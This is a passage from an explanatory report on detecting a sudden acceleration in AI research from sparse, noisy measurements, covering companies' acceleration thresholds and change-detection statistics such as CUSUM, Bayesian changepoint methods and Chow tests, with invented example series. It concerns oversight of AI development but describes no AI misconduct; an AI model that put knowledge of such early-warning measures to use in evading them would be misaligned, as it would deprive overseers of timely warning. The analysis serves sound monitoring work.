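# Detecting a sudden acceleration in AI research from few and noisy measurements

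## What an early warning of faster AI research has to detect

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Leading AI companies now give much of this work to their own AI systems, which write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Better systems may speed up the research that produces even better ones, and progress could then accelerate sharply within months. An early warning is any measurement that would let a company, an outside evaluator or a government recognise the acceleration soon enough to respond.

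Tom Davidson, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic that software progress might run ten times faster if AI could do all the cognitive work of a company's researchers. He defined software progress as every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power, including better training algorithms, data, prompting and tools around a model. He guessed that it had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. At ten times the speed, training algorithms would become some 10,000 times more efficient in one year with no additional chips, a leap almost as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Davidson worried most that this leap might come just as dangerous capabilities emerge and older methods of controlling models stop working.

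Nobody knows how large the speed-up would be. Experiments require computing power and weeks of waiting, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the most sceptical view Davidson described, these bottlenecks would limit the speed-up to two- or threefold, however much AI labour a company had. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, describes some economic models that instead predict many years of progress compressed into months. Experts brought together in July 2025 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, could not agree even on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. A year later, 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta warned in an open letter that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting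 systems", according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

Observers have to infer the pace of AI research from a few indirect measurements. A leading company releases a few major models a year, and each adds one data point. Testing more often can make evaluations less thorough. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a three-month evaluation cycle had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and in 2024 the company moved to a six-month cycle. Staff surveys may reach only a dozen or two people. METR (2026) reviewed a survey at Anthropic and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the company framed the questions.

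Outsiders have less evidence. CSET found that public evidence on the automation of AI R&D comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three figures: how much AI R&D the AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These figures help explain why progress might speed up, but none of them measures the rate of progress. METR saw a great deal of confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still reported that much of what Anthropic kept out of the published version had "multiple plausible interpretations".

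### Four patterns that a short series can confuse

Suppose an evaluator scores the newest model every four months, on a scale where steady exponential progress appears as a straight line that rises two points per reading. Six readings span twenty months. The table compares steady growth with four departures from it.

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
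| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Gradual curvature | 10 | 12 | 14.5 | 17.5 | 21 | 25 |
| Noisy outlier | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 18 | 20 |

A level shift is a single jump, after which growth returns to its old rate. The score gains six points between the third and fourth readings and then goes back to gaining two per reading. A company could produce this pattern by training one model with far more computing power than its predecessors and then improving at the usual rate. Its models would stay above the earlier trend even though its research had not sped up.

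Here, "acceleration" means a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate of growth. For example, the gain per reading goes from two points to four and stays there. The acceleration factor is the new rate divided by the old, in this case 2. (Statisticians call the moment of change, in level or in slope, a trend break or change-point.) A real example is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons had come to grow about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. Because growth compounds, two years at the old rate give ninefold growth, close to what one year gives at the new rate, so the acceleration factor is about 2. The same post includes a forecast that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, in which case the steepening was real but temporary.

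With gradual curvature there is no moment of change. In the table the gain grows by half a point each time. Curvature can arise even when none of the underlying trends has sped up, as revenue figures in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* show. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic came to make up more of it. Suppose one firm has revenue of 9 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their total goes from 10 to 37, then 181, then 1,243, so its annual growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.9-fold even though neither firm's growth rate changes.

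The outlier is a single bad measurement. Perhaps the test happened to suit one model, or someone made a scoring error. The fourth reading is four points above the trend, and the fifth is back on it.

An evaluator has to judge these series as the readings arrive. After four readings, the level shift and the outlier are identical. The fifth separates them, but the level shift and the slope change both score 22 there, so only the fourth reading distinguishes those two, and it may be off by a point or more. A sixth reading helps but takes another four months. The slope change and the gradual curve never differ by more than one point. If individual readings have errors of that size, six of them will not reliably show whether progress suddenly sped up or had been accelerating gradually all along.

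### False alarms, misses and delay

A household water meter can illustrate the benefit of waiting. A family uses about 10 cubic metres a month. Guests and dry spells make monthly use vary with a standard deviation of 1 cubic metre, so about two months in three fall between 9 and 11. The family decides to call a plumber whenever a monthly reading exceeds 12.

A false alarm occurs when the plumber comes and no pipe leaks. If the variation follows a bell curve, 2.3% of leak-free months produce a false alarm, so the false-alarm interval (the average time between alarms when nothing has changed) is about 44 months. Suppose a pipe starts to leak 1 cubic metre a month. Average use rises to 11, and 16% of readings exceed 12. This 16% is the power of a single reading, or the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. The other 84% of readings are misses. The family needs about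 six readings, on average, to catch the leak, and the time from the start of the leak to the phone call is the detection delay. A leak three times as large raises the power to 84%, and the family usually catches it on the first or second reading.

Raising the limit to 13 would lengthen the interval between false alarms to about 62 years, but the small leak would run for nearly four years on average before anyone noticed. The right limit depends on the cost of a needless call compared with that of a flooded cellar. How often readings arrive matters as much as the limit, since six readings take half a year if they are monthly but two years for a model series with one point every four months.

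### Faster researchers, faster software, faster capabilities

Even a clear change in slope may be in the wrong quantity. Uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up a researcher's work, differs from the speed-up of software progress, and both differ from the acceleration of AI capabilities as a whole.

Code output can accelerate without an equal acceleration in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. The acceleration in code output is clear, but Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and productivity is only one input to progress.

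In a worked example from Anthropic's scaling policy, computing power for training and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so "effective" computing power, the product of the two, grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, or 81-fold growth. If computing power still grows threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithmic progress must run three times as fast for overall progress to run twice as fast.

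In general, let *s* be the share of earlier progress (on a logarithmic scale) that came from software, and *f* the factor by which software progress speeds up. As long as computing power grows at its old rate, the overall acceleration factor is

A = (1 − s) + s × f

An overall doubling requires *f* = 3 if *s* is one half, and *f* = 2.5 if *s* is two thirds. These values match the range that *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives for a doubling of capability progress.

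Cotra then estimates how much uplift researchers need to produce a given speed-up in software progress. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress speeds up only by the square root of the uplift, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes about a four- to ninefold uplift. The required uplift also rises over time, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra roughly guesses that sustaining a doubled pace after several months would take a tenfold uplift.

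The same model also shows that a large uplift can have little effect on capability scores. Tools that double every researcher's speed would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast and, with *s* at one half, overall progress 1.2 times as fast. In the series above, the gain per reading would rise from 2 points to 2.4. After three readings the score would be 1.2 points above its old trend, which is well within the error of many tests. A survey could therefore be accurate in finding that researchers work twice as fast, even if the benchmark trend has barely changed. The model assumes equal weights for labour and experiments, and the effect on scores would be even smaller where experiments matter more.

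### The thresholds a detector must serve

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (March 2025), a Forethought research note that Davidson described as rough, sets the danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every twelve months, it would then halve every four, an eightfold saving in a year. Davidson thought a threefold speed-up would probably require AI that could automate more than three quarters of AI R&D tasks.

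He placed the warning sign lower, at a twofold speed-up that is plausibly due to AI. This means making three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, within eighteen months. The long window reduces the chance of mistaking a lucky streak for a lasting speed-up. Companies should measure progress every two months. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough for a warning.

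A window of this kind delays the warning. Suppose software progress jumps overnight to *f* times its old pace. After *t* months, the latest eighteen-month window holds 18 − *t* months at the old pace and *t* months at the new one, so its total reaches three years' worth of progress at the old pace when *t* = 18/(*f* − 1). Even with perfect measurement, an exact doubling takes eighteen months to trigger the warning. A tripling takes nine, and the company would already be working at the danger level during those months. The six-month window shortens these delays to six months and three months. Davidson acknowledged that this warning sign would fail if the acceleration were very sudden, and added another based on testing whether AI can carry out AI R&D tasks on its own.

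Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, models can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in "aggregate capabilities" at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D, and also at twice the fastest rate it saw, over at least three model generations, before such contributions. Second, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

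Anthropic has revised this wording more than once. An earlier version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. The July revision excluded cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the actual pace stays level because other sources of progress have slowed. This suits a detector that looks for trend breaks, since a level pace contains none, but it means that progress could depend heavily on AI without meeting the definition.

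The two thresholds are closer than "threefold" and "twofold" suggest. Davidson guessed in 2023 that software supplies half of all progress. If that is right, the baselines agree, and computing power keeps growing as before, then by the formula above a threefold speed-up of software means exactly a twofold acceleration overall. Forethought's warning sign would then mean an overall acceleration of only 1.5 times, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

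It is hard to say whether the baselines agree. Forethought's baseline has dates, but a young company may lack records for them. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021. Anthropic's current definition has no dates, so someone must decide when the contribution of AI became "significant" and which releases count as generations. Choosing the fastest of several noisy stretches also tends to overstate the true earlier rate, because the stretch that looks fastest is often one whose measurement errors made it look faster than it was. An inflated baseline reduces false alarms but makes a real acceleration easier to miss.

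The choice of metric is also open, because Anthropic does not define "aggregate capabilities". One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. An acceleration confined to that stage would leave the loss curve unchanged. Forethought's unit, the computing power needed to reach a given capability, is more definite, but a company must still convert gains from better prompts and tools into that unit.

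Neither threshold specifies a required level of confidence or a tolerable rate of false alarms. Two evaluators with the same six readings could therefore require different strengths of evidence and reach opposite verdicts while both following the rules. Under both definitions, AI need only be a plausible contributor to the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold can also be met by expected rather than observed progress. The company declared it met on that basis in November 2026, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

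## How fast any alarm can respond at a given false-alarm rate

Statistical theory gives a minimum average detection delay for any false-alarm rate an evaluator chooses to tolerate. Only better or more frequent measurements can lower the minimum for a given rate. The theory grew out of factory quality control, where an inspector samples a production line and must quickly notice when a machine slips out of adjustment.

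Suppose a company tests its newest model every quarter. The score normally rises by an average of 2 points a quarter, and the gains have a standard deviation of 1 point. The last eight gains were 2.3, 1.2, 2.9, 1.8, 3.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1. After the fourth of these gains, the true average rose to 3 points, an acceleration factor of 1.5, but the company doesn't know this. If the company tracks the gains instead of the scores, the change in slope becomes a change in average, which is the case classical theory covers.

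### From single readings to a running sum

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in the 1920s. An inspector plots each reading and investigates any that falls outside a fixed limit. A family that calls a plumber whenever monthly water use exceeds 12 cubic metres is using one. To limit false alarms to one per ten years, or 40 quarterly waves, the company has to set the limit at 3.96 points, which is 1.96 standard deviations above the average. None of the eight gains reaches that limit, although the last four are all above average.

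A Shewhart chart judges each reading by itself, and so, as Bourazas notes in lecture slides on quality control, throws away useful information in the recent past. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a chart that keeps this information, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It starts by expressing each reading as a number of standard deviations above or below the normal average, here called *z*. The running sum *C* then follows the rule

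C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k), starting from C(0) = 0

The alarm sounds when *C* reaches a limit *h*. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set the allowance *k* at half the shift that the inspector wants to detect. Subtracting *k* makes the sum drift down in normal times and up after a shift larger than *k*. The floor at zero keeps a long run of weak quarters from building up a deficit that a real acceleration would have to make up before the alarm could sound.

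The company sets *k* at 0.5 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A limit of 2.02 then gives one false alarm in about 40 waves.

| Quarter | Gain | z | z − 0.5 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
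| 8 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

The high reading in the third quarter raises the sum to 0.4, and the fourth quarter's reading brings it back to zero. The sum then rises every quarter from the fifth on and crosses the limit in the seventh, on the third reading after the change. The Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm interval gives no alarm in any of the eight quarters.

### The least possible delay

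The CUSUM is a running total of evidence. For readings whose errors follow a bell curve, the evidence in one reading for a shift of *d* standard deviations is

s = d × (z − d/2)

This is the log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is after the shift than before it. It averages −d²/2 before the change and +d²/2 afterwards. Statisticians call d²/2 the information per observation. When *d* is 1, *s* is z − 0.5, the fourth column of the table. The sum of 2.3 in the seventh quarter therefore means that the last three gains are about ten times (e to the power 2.3) as probable if the average rose by a point before the fifth quarter as if nothing changed.

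Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, used this quantity to work out how fast an alarm can be. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated an alarm as many tests running side by side. Imagine starting a new test at every wave. Each test adds up the evidence from its own starting point and stops if the total ever reaches a limit *a*. If nothing has changed, any one test has a probability of at most e^(−a) of ever stopping. Lorden proved that the average time until the first of them stops is then at least e^a waves. To guarantee a false-alarm interval of *N* waves, it is enough to set *a* at log N. Once a real change occurs, the test that started at that moment gains d²/2 per wave on average, so it needs roughly this many waves to reach the limit:

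delay ≈ log(N) / (d²/2)

Page's CUSUM raises its alarm exactly when the first of these parallel tests stops. Lorden also proved that no other procedure can achieve a shorter delay as *N* grows large.

The proof depends on how one measures delay. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that no procedure can minimise the average delay for every possible date of the change at once. Lorden therefore used the worst average delay over all possible dates and all possible earlier readings. For a CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change comes. If noise has already pushed the sum to 1, the alarm will usually come sooner. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls the measure pessimistic for this reason. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Moshe Pollak suggested a milder version, which keeps the worst date but averages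 over the earlier readings.

Lorden's result left open whether another rule could be faster at the short false-alarm intervals that people use in practice. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's CUSUM rule is exactly optimal under Lorden's measure, not only in the limit of long intervals. The proof assumes independent readings with known distributions before and after the change. Under those conditions, no alarm with the same false-alarm interval can have a shorter delay, by Lorden's measure, than a well-tuned CUSUM.

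### One false alarm in ten years

To find that floor for quarterly readings, one needs the average number of waves before a CUSUM crosses its limit. No explicit formula exists. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) describes how statisticians compute the answer numerically, by solving an integral equation. David Siegmund's approximation of 1985, which Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use for its simplicity, is accurate enough to do by hand:

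average waves to alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the true shift minus the allowance *k*, and *b* is the limit *h* plus 1.166. The 1.166 corrects for a sum of separate readings usually jumping past its limit. The formula gives the false-alarm interval when the true shift is zero and the delay when the true shift is *d*.

For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5. With no change, Δ is −0.5 and the formula reduces to 2(e^b − b − 1). Setting this equal to 40 waves gives b = 3.19 and so h = 2.02, the limit used in the example. After the change, Δ is +0.5 and the delay is 2(e^(−b) + b − 1), or 4.5 waves. The same steps give the delays for other shifts. Every alarm in the table has a false-alarm interval of 40 waves.

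| Shift (standard deviations) | Acceleration factor in the example | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | Leading-order law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 13.9 waves | 9.7 waves | 29.5 waves |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.9 waves | 4.5 waves | 7.4 waves |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 waves | 1.7 waves | 1.8 waves |

Numerical tables from SAS, a maker of statistical software, confirm the CUSUM column. For a shift of one standard deviation, a limit of 2 gives a false alarm every 38.6 waves and a delay of 4.45 waves. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the delay is 9.7 waves with a false alarm every 39.5 waves. Siegmund's formula slightly underestimates the delay for the largest shift. The tables show a delay of 1.86 waves there with a false alarm every 42.7 waves, so 1.8 is more accurate than 1.7.

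Even the best possible alarm takes about 29 months on average to detect the smallest of these accelerations, 13 months to detect the middle one and five or six months to detect a doubling. The doubling is quick to detect because the example assumes noise only half as large as the normal gain. If the standard deviation of quarterly gains were 2 points instead of 1, a doubling would be a shift of one standard deviation and take 13 months to detect. If it were 4 points, detection would take 29 months.

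The leading-order law is badly wrong in the first two rows. It isn't a valid lower bound there, since the CUSUM's delay is shorter than the law predicts. The error arises because Lorden's guarantee gives only a minimum interval between false alarms. Setting the evidence limit at log 40, or 3.7, keeps false alarms at least 40 waves apart, but by Siegmund's formula the actual interval is about 245 waves, or 61 years. The company would detect an acceleration later in exchange for far more protection than it asked for. A limit of 2.02 is enough to keep false alarms 40 waves apart.

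A closer approximation, which follows from Siegmund's formula when *N* is large, is

delay ≈ (log(N × I) − 1) / I, where I = d²/2

The law keeps log N and drops the other terms. These matter little with a million readings between false alarms, as an engineer might have on a fast sensor. For a shift of one standard deviation, the law then gives 27.6 readings and Siegmund's formula gives 24.2. With 40 waves between false alarms, the dropped terms are nearly half as large as log N. For a shift of half a standard deviation, even the closer approximation fails, and only the full formula works.

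The law does show correctly which improvements help most. Delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, so at one standard deviation, going from one false alarm in ten years to one in twenty would raise the company's average delay from 4.5 waves to 5.6. Accepting one every five years would shorten the delay by about a wave. Halving the noise would cut it from 4.5 waves to about 1.8. More frequent readings also help if each is as good as a quarterly one and their errors are independent. With one false alarm in ten years, monthly readings would cut the average delay from 13 months to about six and a half.

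The ten-year interval is also an average, so a false alarm can come early. With the Shewhart chart, the probability of at least one false alarm is 18% in the first two years and 64% over the full ten.

### Uncertain baselines, correlated errors and changes of unknown size

All these figures assume that the company knows its normal rate of progress exactly, but in practice it has to estimate this rate from a few past readings. With eight readings, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.35 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, ordinary readings look high and the interval between false alarms drops from 40 waves to 14. If it is too high by that amount, false alarms become rare but the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift grows from 4.5 waves to 7.6. The chance of an error at least this large is about one in six in each direction.

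The company also has to estimate the noise. With eight readings, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. If the true noise is 27% larger than the company believes, false alarms come every 18 waves instead of every 40. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, developed methods for designing alarms when part of the baseline is unknown and for calculating their false-alarm rates. Such methods can make the stated false-alarm interval accurate, but they cannot supply the missing information about the baseline. Using older baseline data is risky too, because progress may have had a different pace then.

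Errors can also be correlated from one survey to the next. If a panel of staff overrates its tools in one survey, the same people will probably overrate them in the next, and the CUSUM will count the mistake twice. If the correlation is one half between consecutive surveys and halves with each further survey of separation, the variance of a long average is three times what it would be with independent errors, so over a long series each reading carries only a third of the information. A company that ignores the correlation will get more false alarms than it planned for. To avoid them, it has to raise the limit and wait longer for a real acceleration to trigger the alarm.

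Gains in a score can have the opposite pattern. If a score is a point too high, this quarter's gain is too large and the next one is too small. Tests that fit the whole trend line can use this cancellation, but they must also estimate a slope.

No one knows in advance how large an acceleration will be, and a CUSUM is optimal only for the shift it is tuned to. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests choosing the smallest shift that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would be most harmful to miss. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) avoids this choice by trying every starting date and size of shift and keeping the best fit. For bell-curve errors and an upward shift, the evidence for a change that began *n* readings ago is the square of the sum of the last *n* values of *z*, divided by 2*n*. The GLR takes the largest such value among the starting dates with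 a positive sum.

In the seventh quarter of the example, the best fit is a rise that began in the fifth. The three *z* values since then add up to 3.8, so the GLR is 3.8²/6, or 2.4, compared with 2.3 for the CUSUM. In the eighth quarter the GLR is 3.0 and the CUSUM 2.9, with an estimated shift of 1.2 standard deviations. The GLR is never lower than the evidence for one fixed size, because it uses whichever size fits best. This also makes it fit noise better, so it needs a higher limit to keep false alarms equally rare. Lorden proved that the GLR still achieves the leading-order delay, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky recount, but that delay is a poor guide at 40 waves.

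Not knowing the size of the shift delays detection only slightly over the range that matters here. According to the SAS tables, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation takes 10.0 waves to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 2.0 waves to detect a shift of two standard deviations. A CUSUM tuned to the actual size would take about 9.7 and 1.8 waves, respectively. An ordinary error in the baseline does far more harm, so a company with limited time should work on the baseline first.

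### What a short series leaves to the prior

Unlike a CUSUM, the approach Albert Shiryaev developed in the early 1960s starts from an assumption about how likely an acceleration is. According to Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*, Shiryaev assumed that a change that hasn't yet arrived has the same probability *p* of arriving at each wave. The optimal rule is then to stop as soon as the probability that the change has occurred exceeds a fixed level.

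The calculation is as easy as the CUSUM. Let *R* be the odds that the change has already happened, starting from zero. After each reading,

R(t) = (R(t−1) + p) / (1 − p) × e^(s(t))

where *s* is the same log-likelihood ratio as before. With *p* at one in 40, for example, the odds after the fourth quarter of the example are 0.042. The fifth reading has s = 0.9 and multiplies the odds by 2.46, so they become (0.042 + 0.025)/0.975 × 2.46, or 0.17. That corresponds to a probability of 15%.

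The next table shows the results of applying the rule to the eight gains for three evaluators who differ only in *p*. One expects a change about once in fifty years (1 in 200 waves), another once in ten years (1 in 40) and the third once in two years (1 in 8).

| Quarter | CUSUM | p = 1/200 | p = 1/40 | p = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | under 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 0 | under 1% | 1% | 7% |
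| 3 | 0.4 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3% | 15% | 52% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 4% | 18% | 61% |
| 7 | 2.3 | 15% | 48% | 87% |
| 8 | 2.9 | 24% | 64% | 94% |

After two years of identical data, one of three evaluators who started with different values of *p* is nearly sure that progress has accelerated, and another thinks it unlikely. If each raises the alarm when their probability of an acceleration reaches 50%, one does so in the fifth quarter, one in the eighth and one not at all. The readings are 18 times as likely if a change happened just before the fifth quarter as if there was no change, but the highest value of *p* is 25 times the lowest, so the choice of *p* affects the conclusion more than the company's measurements do.

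The middle column also shows how far to trust a CUSUM alarm. When the alarm sounds in the seventh quarter, the evaluator who expects one acceleration in ten years puts the probability that one has occurred at 48%. We would expect about half, since the alarm also produces one false alarm in ten years.

*Change Detection Algorithms* illustrates the same rule on a series of 50 readings where the true value of *p* is 0.05. Setting *p* to 0.001, fifty times too low, still gives acceptable results, but setting it to 0.9 does not. Fifty readings can make up for a poor guess about *p*, but a company with quarterly data would need more than twelve years to collect that many.

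Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) handles repeated changes and changes of unknown size. It tracks the "run length", the number of readings since the last change. At each new reading, the run length either grows by one or, with a probability called the hazard, drops to zero. The method updates the probability of every possible run length and predicts the next reading from the data within each run, so users don't have to specify the size of the shift in advance. Fearnhead and Liu found the same approach independently in 2007, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

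Suppose the middle evaluator still expects a single upward change but no longer assumes that it is exactly one standard deviation. The evaluator must then assume how likely each size is, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, cut off below zero, is a reasonable choice. With this assumption, the probability of an acceleration after eight quarters drops from 64% to 51%. If the evaluator also allows for slowdowns by using the whole bell curve, the probability of a change in either direction is only 35%.

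Dating the change is even harder. With the size fixed at one standard deviation and *p* at one in 40, the evaluator who accepts that a change took place can assign only a 28% probability to the fifth quarter, when it actually began. The third quarter, which had one good reading but no change, gets 22%.

*BLAST* (2025), which adapts Adams and MacKay's method to streams of images, recommends basing the hazard on knowledge of how changes arise, and assuming a constant hazard when that knowledge isn't available. An engineer can learn from earlier breakdowns how often a machine fails, but AI research has no comparable record of past accelerations.

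More data would slowly bring the three evaluators closer to agreement. After a real shift of one standard deviation, each new reading adds half a unit, on average, to the logarithm of each evaluator's odds. The most sceptical evaluator is 3.8 units behind the least sceptical one, and would need seven or eight more quarterly readings, or almost two years of data, to become as confident as the least sceptical one is now.

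## How many data points it takes to see a steeper trend

The CUSUM example tracked quarterly gains and treated their errors as independent. In a capability index, most of the noise is in the scores, so fitting straight lines to the scores works better. After a real acceleration, each release lies further above the old trend line than the one before, so the evidence grows much faster than the number of releases.

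### Two lines and one break

The simplest model of an acceleration is a straight line with a bend in it:

score = a + b × t + Δ × (time since the break, or zero before it) + noise

The old slope is *b*, in points a year, and the slope increases by Δ at the break, so the acceleration factor is (b + Δ)/b. In the "joined" version, the new line starts where the old one ends. The "free" version adds a jump of unknown size at the break, so the two lines needn't meet.

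The joined version needs less data, but it can show an acceleration when scores have only shifted level. Suppose scores jump five points and then keep growing at the old rate of 15 points a year. A joined line fitted to the next 0.7 years of scores will be too steep by about 1.5 × 5/0.7, or 10.7 points a year. The evaluator would report an acceleration factor of 1.7.

Here are twelve invented scores from models released two months apart:

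104, 103, 108, 113, 110, 114, 120, 119, 127, 127, 136, 142

The true trend rises by 2.5 points per release up to the eighth model and by 5 points after it, a doubling, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the evaluator knows in advance when the break would have come, perhaps because the company handed its experiments to AI agents on a certain day, the standard check is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares how badly one line and two lines miss the data. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the formula, where SSR is the sum of squared misses, *n* the number of readings and *k* the number of coefficients in each line:

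F = [(SSR of one line − SSR of two lines)/k] / [SSR of two lines/(n − 2k)]

One line through all twelve scores has a sum of squared residuals (SSR) of 107.8. Separate lines through the first eight and the last four have a combined SSR of 45.9. The separate lines add two coefficients, a second level and a second slope, and leave eight degrees of freedom, so F is (61.9/2)/(45.9/8), or 5.4. Without a break, F would exceed 4.46 only 5% of the time, so the evaluator can reject a single steady trend at the 5% level.

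### The price of searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date when the trend steepened. The evaluator can run the Chow test at every plausible date and keep the largest F, a method Richard Quandt proposed in 1960. Requiring at least three readings on each side of the date leaves seven candidate dates.

| Last reading before the break | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
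| F | 1.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

Four of the seven values exceed the limit of 4.46, and the true date doesn't have the highest. Because the evaluator keeps the highest of seven values, noise is more likely to be mistaken for a break than in a test of a single date, so the limit has to be higher. Dividing the 5% error equally among the seven dates raises it to 9.8. That is somewhat too strict, because tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, but 5.7 is far below it. The twelve scores are therefore enough to detect the break if its date is known, but inconclusive if it isn't.

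Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest F behaves in large samples. The usual tables don't apply, because the break date is a quantity that exists only if there is a break. Andrews (2003) recomputed the limits in a corrigendum. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample, the 5% limit for a change in one coefficient rises from 3.79 to 8.68. For two coefficients it rises from 5.97 to 11.72. (These limits apply to *k* times F.)

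The 15% rule also delays detection. With four years of data before the break, the search can't consider the true date until more than eight months after it. An early warning needs a test for changes at the very end of a series. *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* (McCracken, 2012) gives evidence that Chow-type tests can find such changes, but the result concerns what happens as data accumulate and offers little help with three or four new readings.

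The Andrews limits are only a rough guide for trends, because they assume explanatory variables whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time (Hansen, 2012, *Structural Breaks*), and the calendar date always increases. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the limits perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the noise varies in size. They recommend a "wild bootstrap". In the simplest version, an evaluator fits one straight line, randomly flips the signs of the misses to make thousands of artificial series without a break, and records the largest F in each series. The new limit is the value that only 5% of these largest F values exceed.

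According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, tests based on the maximum have much less power to detect a change than tests that average over all dates, and the average is the best choice for small changes. But an average doesn't identify a date, and an evaluator needs one to connect the acceleration to a cause.

A long series may contain several breaks. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the theory for estimating their number and dates. The evaluator chooses the dates that minimize the total SSR. Trying every combination would take too long, so Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, use dynamic programming. The method fits a line to every possible stretch of the series once, at most 465 stretches for 30 readings, then uses the stored results to find the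 best combination. The software maker Estima notes that the method can't handle a joined trend whose slope changes while its level doesn't. In a joined trend, each line depends on its neighbour, so the stretches can't be fitted separately.

### Choosing by BIC

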